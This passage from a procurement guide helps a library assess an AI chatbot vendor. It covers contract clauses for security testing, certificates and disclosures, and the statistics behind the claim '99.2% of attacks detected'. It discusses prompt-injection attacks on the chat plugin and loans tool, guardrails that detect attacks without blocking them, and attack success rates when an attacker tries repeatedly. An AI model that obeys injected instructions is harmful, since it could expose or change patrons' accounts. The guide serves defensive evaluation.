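Without permission to test, the library's tester might breach the vendor's terms or break a computer misuse law. Vendors may limit the permission to a demonstration copy, a single date or the model alone. Testing only the model would miss the plugin faults that Kaya and colleagues found. The contract should therefore permit testing of the whole chatbot system and require the vendor to obtain permission from its cloud host and model supplier. A separate copy is acceptable, and safer for patrons, if it has the same settings as the public service.

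Under GSA's March draft, the government could run automated tests on the deployed system at any time and keep its test material secret. The contractor had to provide the tools for these tests. OMB tells federal agencies to make sure they can evaluate a system regularly, for example quarterly, and to require vendors to provide the necessary access and time.

A vendor may accept tests by library staff but want to approve any outside auditor. It has good reason to object to a competitor, but a general veto would let it choose who examines it. The contract should allow any qualified auditor who has no competing business and signs a confidentiality agreement. The auditor will need the system instructions, settings and logs, and someone at the vendor who can answer questions. The contract should fix the price of that person's time, because a high fee could prevent the library from using its right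 to an audit.

The library needs permission to publish its test results so that it can warn other libraries. Vendors may want a veto, but a delay before publication would give them time to fix a fault without letting them suppress the results. GSA's March draft barred disclosure of the contractor's confidential documents unless the law required it, but gave the government ownership of its own test data and methods. The library's contract can make the same division. It should not promise complete secrecy, because the county may have to release documents under public records law.

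If the vendor disclosed its test methods, the library would be able to see what the 99.2% figure includes. The vendor should list the types of attack scenario it tried, the number of each, how it judged the results, which version it tested and what failed. The March draft of the GSA's AI clause required a contractor to provide only "existing" documentation, so a contractor that kept few records would have had little to disclose. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* reports that the June version also exempted trade secrets. The final clause still lets the government request testing methods related to "unbiased AI principles", according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Those tests concern bias, so the library needs its own wording to cover attack tests.

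### Changes, faults and incidents

A vendor can replace the model or a filter overnight, which may make earlier test results invalid. FedScoop reports that the final GSA clause gives contractors seven days to report a material change that weakens guardrails or makes answers less truthful. The notice can so come after the change. A new payments tool might also fall outside this duty, since it could give an attacker more to reach without weakening any guardrail. The library should define a material change as any change to the model, instructions, filters, data sources or tools that can make earlier results invalid.

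In its March draft, GSA asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer access to a major new model version for 30 days before replacing the old one. OMB encourages agencies to require contractors to return to the previous version if the new one falls below the agreed standard. That may be impossible once the model supplier has withdrawn the old version. In that case, the library should be able to suspend the service without paying for it.

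The contract should set deadlines for fixes, because a vendor that promises only "reasonable efforts" can wait for its next product release. The library should grade each fault's severity after hearing the vendor's view, and the clock should start when the library reports the fault. Vendors may want to do the grading themselves and start the clock only after they have confirmed the fault. The library should set one deadline for stopping the harm and another for the permanent repair, since a vendor can switch off loan renewals within hours even if the repair takes weeks. GSA's March draft contained no deadline for repairing security faults, so the library cannot copy one from there.

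GSA requires notice of a security incident within 72 hours of discovery, followed by daily updates. Its March draft covered both suspected and confirmed incidents, and a vendor may try to remove the word "suspected". The June version could have required notice of supply-chain incidents that had no direct effect on government data. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final clause covers only incidents that affect a model used for the contract and may affect government data. This spares agencies many irrelevant notices, but the library should still ask to be told about successful attacks on other customers of the same product, because the same attacks may work on its own chatbot.

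### Logs, data and suppliers

Without logs, the library can't reconstruct an attack or find out whose records an attacker saw. The final GSA clause requires contractors to provide a summary of the steps a chatbot records when it retrieves documents or uses tools, according to MeriTalk. But according to Mondaq, GSA removed logs and metadata, which the March draft had included, from the outputs it defines as government data. The contract should therefore give the library a right to copies of the logs.

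Deleting logs quickly helps protect patron privacy. The contract can allow the vendor to do this routinely if it also requires the vendor to preserve relevant logs as soon as anyone suspects an incident. GSA's March draft required logs to be preserved for at least 90 days after an incident, which would be a reasonable minimum for the library.

Limits on reuse keep patrons' questions out of the vendor's other products. Contractors may not use government data to train models or inform advertising, or sell it to third parties, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). A vendor might ask for an exception for "anonymised" data or "service improvement", but a question about a rare illness in a small town can identify the person who asked it. The limits should also cover the library's secret test questions. If the vendor trains its filter on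 them, the next score could rise even if the filter is no better at catching new attacks.

The vendor depends on other companies, so its duties must extend to them. The final GSA clause passes duties to subcontractors that handle government data, so it might not cover a company that writes the plugin's code but never receives patrons' messages. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that the main contractor remains responsible even if it doesn't control the model, although it may rely on the model supplier to report changes and incidents.

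A vendor may argue that the model supplier is not a subcontractor because it sells everyone the same service on standard terms. GSA's March draft dealt with this by making the contractor responsible for any company that provided or operated the AI system, with or without a subcontract. The library should use similar wording and ask for a list of those companies.

### Suspension and exit

The right to suspend lets the library stop the harm while it investigates. GSA's final clause allows the government to suspend use at any time. The vendor may still charge for the idle service, so the library should also negotiate the right to stop paying. The library can remove the plugin from its own web page without the vendor's help, but it should also cancel the chatbot's login to the loans system, which might otherwise still work.

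When the contract ends, the library needs its documents, instructions and settings in a format another vendor can read, and written confirmation that the old vendor has deleted any library data it still holds. Vendors can weaken these protections by charging export fees or keeping backups. They may also limit their liability. If the government ends a contract for cause, GSA's final clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, according to FedScoop. On a $20,000 order, the cap is $5,000, which may not cover the cost of moving to another system.

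### Three sample clauses

The library could start with the following wording, which its lawyer would need to adapt. The time limits are suggestions.

> **Testing.** The Library, and any tester or auditor it appoints who has signed a confidentiality agreement, may test the security of the whole chatbot system, including the plugin, filters and connected tools, before launch and during the contract. The Vendor must obtain any permission it needs from its suppliers. The Library owns its test material and results, and the Vendor may use only the examples the Library releases to it. The Library may publish its results once the Vendor has fixed the faults, or 90 days after reporting them, whichever comes first.

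> **Changes.** The Vendor must give 30 days' written notice of any material change and let the Library test the new version during that time. If the new version fails the Library's acceptance test, the Vendor must keep the previous one in service. If the Vendor cannot do so, the Library may suspend the service and stop paying. The Vendor may act at once to stop an attack, but must tell the Library within one working day.

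> **Faults.** If a fault exposes patrons' records or lets someone act on their accounts, the Vendor must stop the harm within 24 hours of the Library's report and repair the fault within 14 days. The Library decides how serious a fault is after hearing the Vendor's view. The Library owes no fees for a service it has suspended because of a serious fault, and may end the contract without penalty if the fault remains after 30 days.

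A vendor may reasonably ask for longer periods, especially if the repair depends on its model supplier. The library can be flexible about the repair date but much less flexible about the 24-hour deadline, because the vendor can always meet it by switching a feature off.

### Published models

OMB's M-25-22 lists the subjects that federal contracts must cover but provides few finished clauses. The GSA clause is closer to usable contract text, although it deals mainly with data. The government's right to assess a model covers bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors", but doesn't expressly mention attacks.

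The UK's Modular Security Schedules give government departments security terms for different kinds of contract. They cover suppliers' information security in general, so a chatbot buyer would have to add tests for prompt injection. The EU model clauses for buying AI have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Both versions are voluntary and leave matters such as payment and liability to the main contract.

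The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly state and local agencies that grew out of work by the City of San José, publishes a vendor agreement that members and others can attach to their contracts. It also has a fact sheet that vendors use to describe their AI systems.

| Model | Written for | What the library can use | What the library must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | US federal agencies | Secret test data and time to evaluate | Finished wording and a right to publish |
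| GSA clause | Buyers using GSA contracts | Suspension at any time and 72-hour notice | Attack tests and a right to the logs |
| UK Modular Security Schedules | UK government departments | General security duties | Tests for prompt injection |
| EU model clauses | Public bodies in the EU | The lighter version, for ordinary AI | Payment, liability and local law |
| GovAI Coalition agreement | State and local agencies | A ready-made attachment to a purchase contract | The library's own tests and deadlines |

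The GovAI agreement is probably the best starting point for a county because it was meant for such buyers. The library can then add OMB's rule on secret test data and GSA's right to suspend.

### Trade secrets and confidential access

Vendors have reasonable objections to some of these terms. Attackers could use a published account of how a filter works, and competitors could copy test scenarios that were expensive to write. Tests on a shared service may disrupt it for other customers. Small vendors may leave the public-sector market if every county sends them a different list of demands.

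PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the greater protection for intellectual property in GSA's June draft but wanted the provisions narrowed further. It also said the duties passed to developers of open-weight models were unworkable. Anyone can download and run such a model, so its developer may not know who is using it. After GSA issued the final clause, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said parts of it could still discourage technology companies from selling to government, as FedScoop reported.

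Confidential access answers most of the objection about secrets. The vendor shows its filter rules and test scenarios to an auditor, who may not copy or disclose them. The auditor then gives the library a signed opinion stating the number and severity of the failures. GSA's March draft similarly required contractors to provide documents under "appropriate confidentiality protections". The county's lawyer should check what public records law allows the county to withhold before the county promises confidentiality.

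The library then has to trust the auditor's judgement, because it can't read the material itself. It should still insist on knowing which version the vendor tested, how many scenarios it ran and how many failed. An attacker couldn't learn how the filter works from these facts.

### When the buyer cannot negotiate

A library that pays a few hundred dollars a month may get standard terms with no offer to discuss them. Several libraries buying together have a better chance of negotiating, because the vendor would lose all of them by refusing and needs to negotiate only once. Their contract should let members share test results.

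A small buyer can also use a contract that another public body has already negotiated, which is called "piggybacking". GSA's purchasing schedule has offered products from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to state and local governments since August 2025, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026) reports that in October 2026 GSA added a 40% discount on usage-based access to Anthropic's models, with no minimum purchase. These deals lower the price of a model, but the library would still need someone to supply the plugin, filters and connection to its loans system.

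Piggybacking also means accepting terms that somebody else chose, which is how FEMA lost the ability to require later tests. Before joining a contract, the library should check who may test the system, when the vendor must fix faults, and whether these rights belong to every buyer or only to the body that signed first. If the library would lack these rights, the vendor may agree to add them in a short addendum.

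If the vendor refuses, the library can put less at risk by settling for version A, which reads only public pages. A monthly subscription is also safer than a three-year contract, and the library can withhold the first payment until the chatbot passes its acceptance test.

If a vendor won't allow any test of a chatbot connected to patrons' accounts, the library should not give the chatbot that access. If the vendor won't allow tests of a simpler version either, the library can do without the chatbot and improve its website's search box and common questions page instead.

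## Reading the vendor's certificates and disclosures

A vendor that accepts the invented library's clauses still has to support its claims, and most vendors start with documents they already have. The library's vendor sends a SOC 2 report, an ISO certificate, a penetration-test summary, a model card and a completed questionnaire. Outsiders checked some of these, but only the vendor's own staff checked others. Possibly none of them covers the chatbot the library is about to buy.

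For each document, the library should write down who wrote it, who checked it, what it covers and what it leaves out.

| Document | Who wrote it | Who checked it | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | The company describes its system; an accountancy firm adds an opinion | The accountancy firm, which the company pays | Whether suitable controls existed on one date | Whether they worked afterwards; usually, attacks on the model |
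| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The same | The same | Whether the controls worked over a period, often 3 to 12 months | Suppliers outside the report; usually, attacks on the model |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A certification body | The certification body, which the company pays | How the company manages information security | Whether a particular product resists attack |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The certification body, which the company pays | How the company manages its work on AI | Whether a particular chatbot is safe or accurate |
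| FedRAMP certification | The provider writes the evidence | FedRAMP and usually an independent assessor | A cloud service that handles federal data | The buyer's own settings and anything outside the defined service |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The vendor | Often nobody outside the vendor | The vendor's answers about its AI controls | Proof that the answers are true |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | The vendor and a certification body | The certification body | Adds an outside check of how the company manages AI | Attacks on the buyer's chatbot |
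| Penetration-test summary | A testing firm, or the vendor in its own words | The testing firm, which the vendor pays | Agreed targets, over a few days or weeks | Every other target; often, prompt injection |
| Model or system card | The model's developer | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | The model and the developer's own safeguards | The vendor's plugin, instructions, filters and tools |
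| Completed questionnaire | The vendor's staff | Often nobody | Whatever the vendor chose to answer | Whatever it left blank or vague |

### Reports, certificates and cards

SOC 2 is a reporting framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Suppose a company promises to cancel the logins of employees who leave. For a Type 1 report, the accountants check whether the company had a suitable procedure on a given date. A Type 2 report is much better evidence because the accountants pick people who left during the period it covers and check whether their logins stopped working.

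A SOC 2 audit produces a report rather than a certificate, though vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". In the report, the accountants may qualify their opinion because they found a serious problem, and they list smaller failures as exceptions. The library should ask for the full report and read the opinion and exceptions first. It should also check whether the report covers privacy and confidentiality, which are optional topics. If the audit period ended months ago, the vendor may add a "bridge letter", its own unaudited statement that nothing important has changed since.

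An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers a company's management system, meaning how it identifies risks, assigns responsibility for them and corrects its mistakes. It normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The company chooses its controls and explains its choices in a "statement of applicability", which the library should request with the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. A company could hold both certificates and still sell a chatbot that obeys forged messages, because the auditors examine how the company handles such risks and don't need to try the attack.

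The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs a program called STAR for AI. At Level 1, a vendor answers a questionnaire about its AI controls and publishes the answers in the Alliance's registry. Level 2 adds an outside assessment, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A STAR badge in a sales presentation could mean either level, so the library should check the registry to see which one the vendor has.

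A penetration test report may be the most relevant document the vendor provides, because it describes actual attacks. Testing firms usually leave technical details out of the summary, which is reasonable, but the library still needs the list of targets, the dates, the number of serious findings and the result of any retest. It should also ask whether the testers tried both direct and indirect prompt injection.

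Model cards describe a model before a vendor builds anything around it. TAIRC notes that a card cannot establish how the model behaves once someone adds retrieval, instructions and filters. A system card usually covers the developer's model and safeguards, but the library's chatbot system has many more parts. TAIRC also warns that a file can become misleading even if every statement in it is true. For example, a card may accurately describe last year's model after the vendor has moved to a new one.

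### FedRAMP's classes and the 20x route

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP now grants cloud services "certification" instead of "authorization", to avoid confusion with an agency's own authorization to operate. It also replaced its Low, Moderate and High levels with four classes, from A to D.

FedRAMP warns that its classes indicate how much assurance information a provider supplies to federal customers, not how secure the service is. Some companies with excellent security choose Class A or B to keep their prices down. FedRAMP presumes that Class A is adequate for pilots and for very low risks, such as processing public information. It presumes that Class B is adequate for most low-impact agency systems, Class C for most low- or moderate-impact systems, and Class D for most systems of any impact. By this scale, Class A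 might be enough for a chatbot that answers only from the library's public pages, but it would be weak support for one that reads borrowers' accounts.

FedRAMP also has two routes to certification. The older one, Rev5, relies mainly on paperwork that describes the service at a single point in time. The new one, 20x, requires providers to supply security measurements, called Key Security Indicators, and to keep validating them. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x was no longer just a pilot and opened it for Classes A to C in August. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027.

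The AI company Perplexity was the first to complete the full FedRAMP 20x process at Class C, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026). MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* reports that 26 companies had earlier received limited pilot certifications, and that the final rules require more assurance than the pilot did. A vendor that advertises "FedRAMP 20x" could hold either a pilot or a full certification. The library should ask which one it holds, along with the route, class and date.

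A provider can use other certificates to obtain Class A. FedRAMP (2026) accepts a SOC 2 Type 2 report from the past 12 months as the starting point and lets the provider choose whether to have an independent assessor check the application before submission. A library that receives both a SOC 2 report and a Class A certification may therefore be looking at much the same evidence twice. Applicants must also answer some further FedRAMP rules, and FedRAMP tells them that "just saying 'see SOC 2 report' is not particularly helpful". The seven indicators they must address cover areas such as logging changes, restricting network traffic and managing accounts, but none is specifically about prompt injection. FedRAMP does not accept outside frameworks as a route to the higher classes.

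For the higher classes, the assessor's independence matters more. FedRAMP allows assessors to advise a provider on its security but expects them to stay independent enough to challenge its claims. The ProPublica investigation *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) suggests that even several layers of review can fail. It reports that FedRAMP approved a large Microsoft cloud product although its reviewers could not vouch for the product's security. Microsoft had not fully explained how it protected sensitive data moving between servers. The case shows why a buyer should ask to see the evidence behind an approval, but the reviewers reached their verdict in 2024, before 20x existed, so it doesn't show that the new route has the same weakness.

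A county may have trouble getting that evidence. Providers must share it with FedRAMP and with the federal agencies that use the service, but FedRAMP (2026) lets them decide whether to share it with anyone else. The library can ask for it under a confidentiality agreement. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a draft from May, does not bind a county, but a vendor might cite it as a reason not to provide more. The draft restricted federal agencies from adding security requirements to a certified service without a demonstrable need, but it allowed them to ask general questions about the evidence.

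### How to read a scope statement

A scope statement lists the company, products, sites and dates a document covers. It may be a line on a certificate or several pages in a report, and the library should read it first.

A FedRAMP certification may not cover everything a customer buys. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), the provider defines the service to be certified, and must include everything likely to handle federal customers' data or affect the security of that data. If it relies on another company's service, it must document how it uses that service and limits the risk. Software that customers install on their own systems is generally out of scope, which might exclude a chat plugin that a library installs on its website. A vendor may also run one version for federal agencies and another for everyone else, so a county that buys the ordinary version could get a service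 that FedRAMP never reviewed.

A supplier's certification doesn't cover its customers' products. If the library's vendor built its chatbot on Perplexity's certified service, the vendor would still need separate evidence that its own plugin, instructions and connection to the loans system are secure.

The scope statements show that the documents in the invented vendor's folder offer the library less assurance than they first seem to. The SOC 2 Type 2 report belongs to the hosting company and covers its data centres. The vendor's own ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers "development and support of the live-chat platform", an older product in which human staff answer the questions. The penetration testers spent five days on the website where customers change their settings. The model card comes from the model supplier and describes a version that the vendor has since replaced.

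The library can match these documents to the parts of its chatbot system.

| Part | Evidence in the folder | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | The hosting company's SOC 2 Type 2 report | How the vendor configured its own account |
| Settings website | Penetration-test summary | Proof that the vendor fixed the faults |
| Chat plugin | Possibly the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Confirmation that the certificate covers it, and a test |
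| System instructions and retrieval | None | A test with hostile text in the documents |
| Guardrail | The vendor's "99.2% detected" | An outside check of the figure |
| Model | A model card | The card for the version now in use |
| Loans tool | None | A test of what the chatbot's login can open |
| Log | The hosting company's report, for the servers | Which of the vendor's staff can read patrons' questions |

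The best evidence covers the data centres, and there is almost none for the loans tool or for the plugin, the part in which Kaya and colleagues found serious faults. The hosting report is still useful because the library could never inspect a data centre itself. The report lets it concentrate on the other rows.

If the vendor later obtains a SOC 2 report of its own, the library should look for the term "subservice organisations". These are suppliers the vendor depends on, such as the model supplier or the firm that sells the guardrail. Accountants often use the "carve-out" method, naming these suppliers in the report without testing their controls. The less common "inclusive" method also covers tests of the suppliers' controls. The report may also list "complementary user entity controls", which are tasks the customer must do. For the library, one might be cancelling a librarian's access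 to the settings website when she leaves. If the library neglects this, the vendor's controls may not be enough.

A small vendor may have no SOC 2 report because it cannot afford one. That doesn't make its chatbot insecure, and the library can ask for direct evidence instead, such as a penetration test of the plugin. The library has more reason to doubt a vendor that presents its hosting company's report as its own.

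### What vendors disclosed on 39 fact sheets

Questionnaires could fill some of these gaps, since a buyer can ask about any part. The GovAI Coalition, whose vendor agreement a county might attach to its contract, grew out of this idea. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, city staff had found vendors hesitant to share information about privacy and data use, and in November 2023 they called a meeting of about 50 agencies with the same problem. By August 2025 the coalition had over 850 member agencies. Its FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for vendors.

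Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied what vendors do with it. They collected 39 completed sheets, all they could obtain by October 2025, including some that are not public. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies, for about 20 hours in total.

Two of the researchers scored the sheets separately, then settled their disagreements. They used a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, to rate four subjects: intended use and its limits, governance, training data, and testing. For performance results, the scale worked as follows.

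| Score | What the vendor has to provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about its tests, or reassurance without specifics | An office chatbot with "high accuracy" in internal tests and customer feedback |
| 2 | Some information, such as a result without a method | An office chatbot with 79.5% precision and a target of 90% |
| 3 | Methods, results, who did the testing, and when the vendor retests | None of the 39 sheets |

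Vendors did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score on training data. Typical answers were that a dataset was "collected with proprietary methods" or that it consisted of "tens of thousands of images".

Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, although the paper elsewhere puts the number with the lowest score at 22. Of those 21, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Other vendors gave a number but described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a buyer could not repeat one or compare two products. Some vendors answered the question about performance with a business benefit, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time".

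The library vendor's claim of "10,000 attack scenarios, 99.2% detected" would score a 2 on this scale because it is a result without a method. That still puts it ahead of more than half the sheets. Working out what the number could mean requires details that vendors rarely volunteer.

A vendor could also complete the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* without mentioning an attack. Its "robustness" question is about how the system handles outliers (unusual data). Under "data protection", vendors list the frameworks they follow and certifications such as SOC 2, but are not asked for the scope or the report. A library that relies on the template has to add its own questions about prompt injection, the plugin and connected tools.

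### Why the answers are so thin

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they treat anything they write to a government as public. One said that "what you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands" through a freedom-of-information request. Vendors particularly wanted to protect their methods, including how they write their prompts. Their fear is reasonable, since an earlier form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, warned vendors that the Coalition might publish their answers.

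Other vendors could not have answered fully even if they had wanted to, because they build on models from larger companies and do not know what data those companies used. If the library's vendor bought its guardrail from a security firm, it may not know what data that firm used either.

The sheets also serve as advertising. The Coalition keeps a searchable registry of them, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Vendors risk little by giving vague answers, because the Coalition mainly checks whether a sheet is complete and leaves each agency to judge its accuracy. Many agencies lack staff who can do that. One city's finance specialist said they did not care how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem.

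The sample probably overstates how much vendors disclose, because all of those in it had chosen to join a scheme meant to encourage openness, and those that did not join may disclose less. But the study measured what vendors write in a document they expect to become public, and some might tell a buyer much more in confidence. The scoring also involved judgement, because the scale was not designed for this form. Even so, a typical sheet probably does not contain enough for a technical assessment, and the researchers advise local governments not to attempt one from the FactSheet alone. They also advise the Coalition not to base a quality certification only on vendors' answers.

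### Turning vague answers into questions

Kuehnert and colleagues are more positive about using the FactSheet to start a conversation. A privacy specialist described a vendor that answered honestly, though imperfectly, because it knew the questions were not a trap. One vendor said that sharing more with state and local governments had led to better opportunities. Both sides said they returned to the answers during later talks and pilots.

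This finding is based on interviews. The researchers did not compare buyers who followed up with buyers who didn't, so they can't say how often a second question produces a better answer. But asking takes little effort, and even a vague answer shows the buyer what to ask about next. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", and the researchers suggest asking what the reviews involve.

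The library could send its vendor these questions:

- **"We are SOC 2 certified."** Which company does the report name, what period does it cover, and does it include this chatbot? Which suppliers did the accountants leave out, and what exceptions did they find?
- **"We are ISO certified."** What is the exact wording of the scope, and may we see the statement of applicability?
- **"An outside firm tested our product."** Which parts did it attack, on what dates, and did it try prompt injection? Which faults are still open?
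- **"High accuracy in internal testing."** What questions did you use, who judged the answers, and which version did you test?
- **"10,000 attack scenarios, 99.2% detected."** Did the attacks go through the plugin on a web page, with the loans tool switched on? May we or our auditor see the ones the guardrail missed?
- **"Performance depends on the use case."** What did the chatbot get wrong for another library, or for a customer with a similar tool?
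- **"Our model supplier handles that."** Which of its documents covers the point, and does it have to tell you when something changes?
- **"We update the system frequently."** What have you changed since each of these documents was written?
- **"A person reviews the output."** Who reviews it, how many conversations do they read, and can they stop an answer before a patron sees it?

The library should ask for dated, written answers that name the person responsible. The vendor may have good reasons for not knowing something about its model supplier, but it should know about its own plugin and the permissions it gave the chatbot in the loans system.

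Kuehnert and colleagues also suggest that governments share their experience as buyers. Before the library signs, a librarian could call two or three of the vendor's public-sector customers and ask what they learned about the product after buying it.

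## Working out what attack counts and detection rates mean

The library vendor's claim, "10,000 attack scenarios, 99.2% detected", means that in one test the guardrail flagged 9,920 scripted attacks and missed 80. The library can't tell from this how safe its patrons' accounts would be. For that it also needs to know:

- which version of the chatbot system the vendor tested, and with which parts switched on
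- who wrote the attack scenarios
- how many are distinct, and how many are reworded copies
- which languages they cover
- whether each attack got one attempt or several
- whether the attacker could change tactics after a failure
- who or what judged the results
- how often the guardrail flags harmless messages
- whether the vendor tuned the guardrail on the same scenarios
- whether "detected" means that the system blocked the attack

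Buyers get little official help with such figures. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments from procurement specialists, among others. But a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, leaves out both red-team testing and the interpretation of results. Still, interpreting the figures mostly takes simple arithmetic, which non-specialist staff can do.

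Real announcements often contain fewer numbers than the invented one. Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* reports that ASAPP, which sells customer-service AI, continuously tests its systems for "more than 50 vulnerability types", uses automated graders, and tracks the attack success rate for each model update. The programme sounds sensible, since it covers retrieved documents and connected tools as well as the model. However, a "vulnerability type" is a category that could contain one attack or a thousand, and the announcement gives no success rate. Help Net Security's *Novee introduces autonomous AI red teaming to hunt LLM vulnerabilities* reports that Novee, a security company, advertises "sophisticated attack scenarios" without giving a count. Both companies may have the details and share them with customers who ask.

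### When "detected" does not mean "blocked"

Arcjet (2026) announced a product that detects hostile prompts before they reach the model and gives developers a "decision point" where they can block them. This is a reasonable design, because the developer knows more about the application than the guardrail's maker does. But detecting and blocking are then separate steps, so one customer might block all flagged messages while another only logs them.

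The difference can be huge. Suppose that one attack in four would work on the library's chatbot if nothing blocked it, and that the attacks the guardrail misses are no stronger than the rest. Then:

> attack success rate = share of attacks not blocked × share of unblocked attacks that work

Suppose a guardrail detects 99.2% of attacks, and 25% of attacks succeed when nothing is blocked. If the chatbot blocks everything the guardrail flags, only the missed 0.8% can do harm. If those also succeed 25% of the time, the attack success rate is 0.008 × 0.25, or 0.2%. If the guardrail only logs what it flags, the rate stays at 25%. The vendor could truthfully report "99.2% detected" in both cases.

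A guardrail that inspects only the finished answer may detect an attack too late, after the loans tool has cancelled someone's reservation.

### The margin of error

Even a carefully run test covers only a sample of the attacks that people might try. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test questions as if someone had drawn them at random from a much larger pool, and reporting how far the score could differ from the score on the whole pool. If each result is independent of the others, the calculation needs only the score, *p*, and the number of tests, *n*:

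> standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)
>
> 95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

For the library's vendor, *p* is 0.992 and *n* is 10,000. The standard error is √(0.992 × 0.008 ÷ 10,000), about 0.0009, so the interval runs from about 99.0% to 99.4%. If someone repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

This result is precise only for attacks from the same pool. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes a system's performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its performance on the wider set of similar questions. The library cares about the second measure, and NIST found that its intervals are larger. Neither measure covers attacks of a different kind. If all 10,000 scenarios are in English, the interval doesn't apply to attacks in Spanish. Attackers also look for whatever works rather than picking at random.

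### Ten thousand variants of fifty attacks

A vendor can quickly produce 10,000 attacks by writing 50 templates and having software generate 200 variants of each. The variants of one template resemble each other, so a guardrail that catches one will probably catch most of the others. The 10,000 results therefore contain much less information than results from 10,000 independent attacks would.

The amount lost depends on the correlation between results from the same template, written *ρ*. At 0, the result for one variant gives no clue about the next. At 1, the guardrail catches or misses all 200 together. With *m* variants per template:

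> effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If *ρ* is 0.5, the effective sample is 10,000 ÷ (1 + 199 × 0.5), or about 100. The simple interval no longer works, because its upper end would be above 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem for rates close to 0 or 100%:

> [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

If *n* is 100, the range is about 95% to 99.9%. At 95%, the guardrail would miss one attack in 20, more than six times as many as the vendor reported.

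| Correlation within a template | Effective sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 99.0 to 99.4% |
| 0.1 | about 480 | 97.9 to 99.7% |
| 0.3 | about 165 | 96.3 to 99.8% |
| 0.5 | about 100 | 94.9 to 99.9% |

The correlation of 0.5 is a slightly pessimistic assumption. With only 80 misses, the vendor's results could show a correlation of at most about 0.4, and only if all 80 came from one template. Using 0.4 instead would hardly change the interval. But if all the misses did come from one template, the guardrail would have missed 80 of that template's 200 variants, and an attacker who found the template would get past it 40% of the time. The library should therefore ask for each template's results as well as the average.

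Miller found the same effect in ordinary AI tests. One set of 2,500 maths questions consists of 250 questions translated into several languages. Allowing for the translations made the standard error 1.88 times as large. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the shared passages made it about three times as large. Likewise, a vendor that translates 1,000 attacks into ten languages has written 1,000 attacks, not 10,000, although its results for each language are useful.

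### Attackers who try again

A detection rate usually describes one attempt, and an attacker can make many. If the guardrail misses each attempt with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of *k* attempts is:

> 1 − (1 − q)^k

If *q* is 0.8%, one person who makes 100 attempts in a free afternoon has a 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%, chance of getting at least one attack past the guardrail. How serious that miss rate seems depends on who is attacking. If 40 strangers each tried one attack a month, the guardrail would miss about one every three months.

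Published results for Anthropic's Claude models show that real attempts are not independent. The figures for an older model, Opus 4.5, come from tests by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figures for the other two models come from Anthropic's own documentation, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

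| Model | Attack success on 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Reported attack success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

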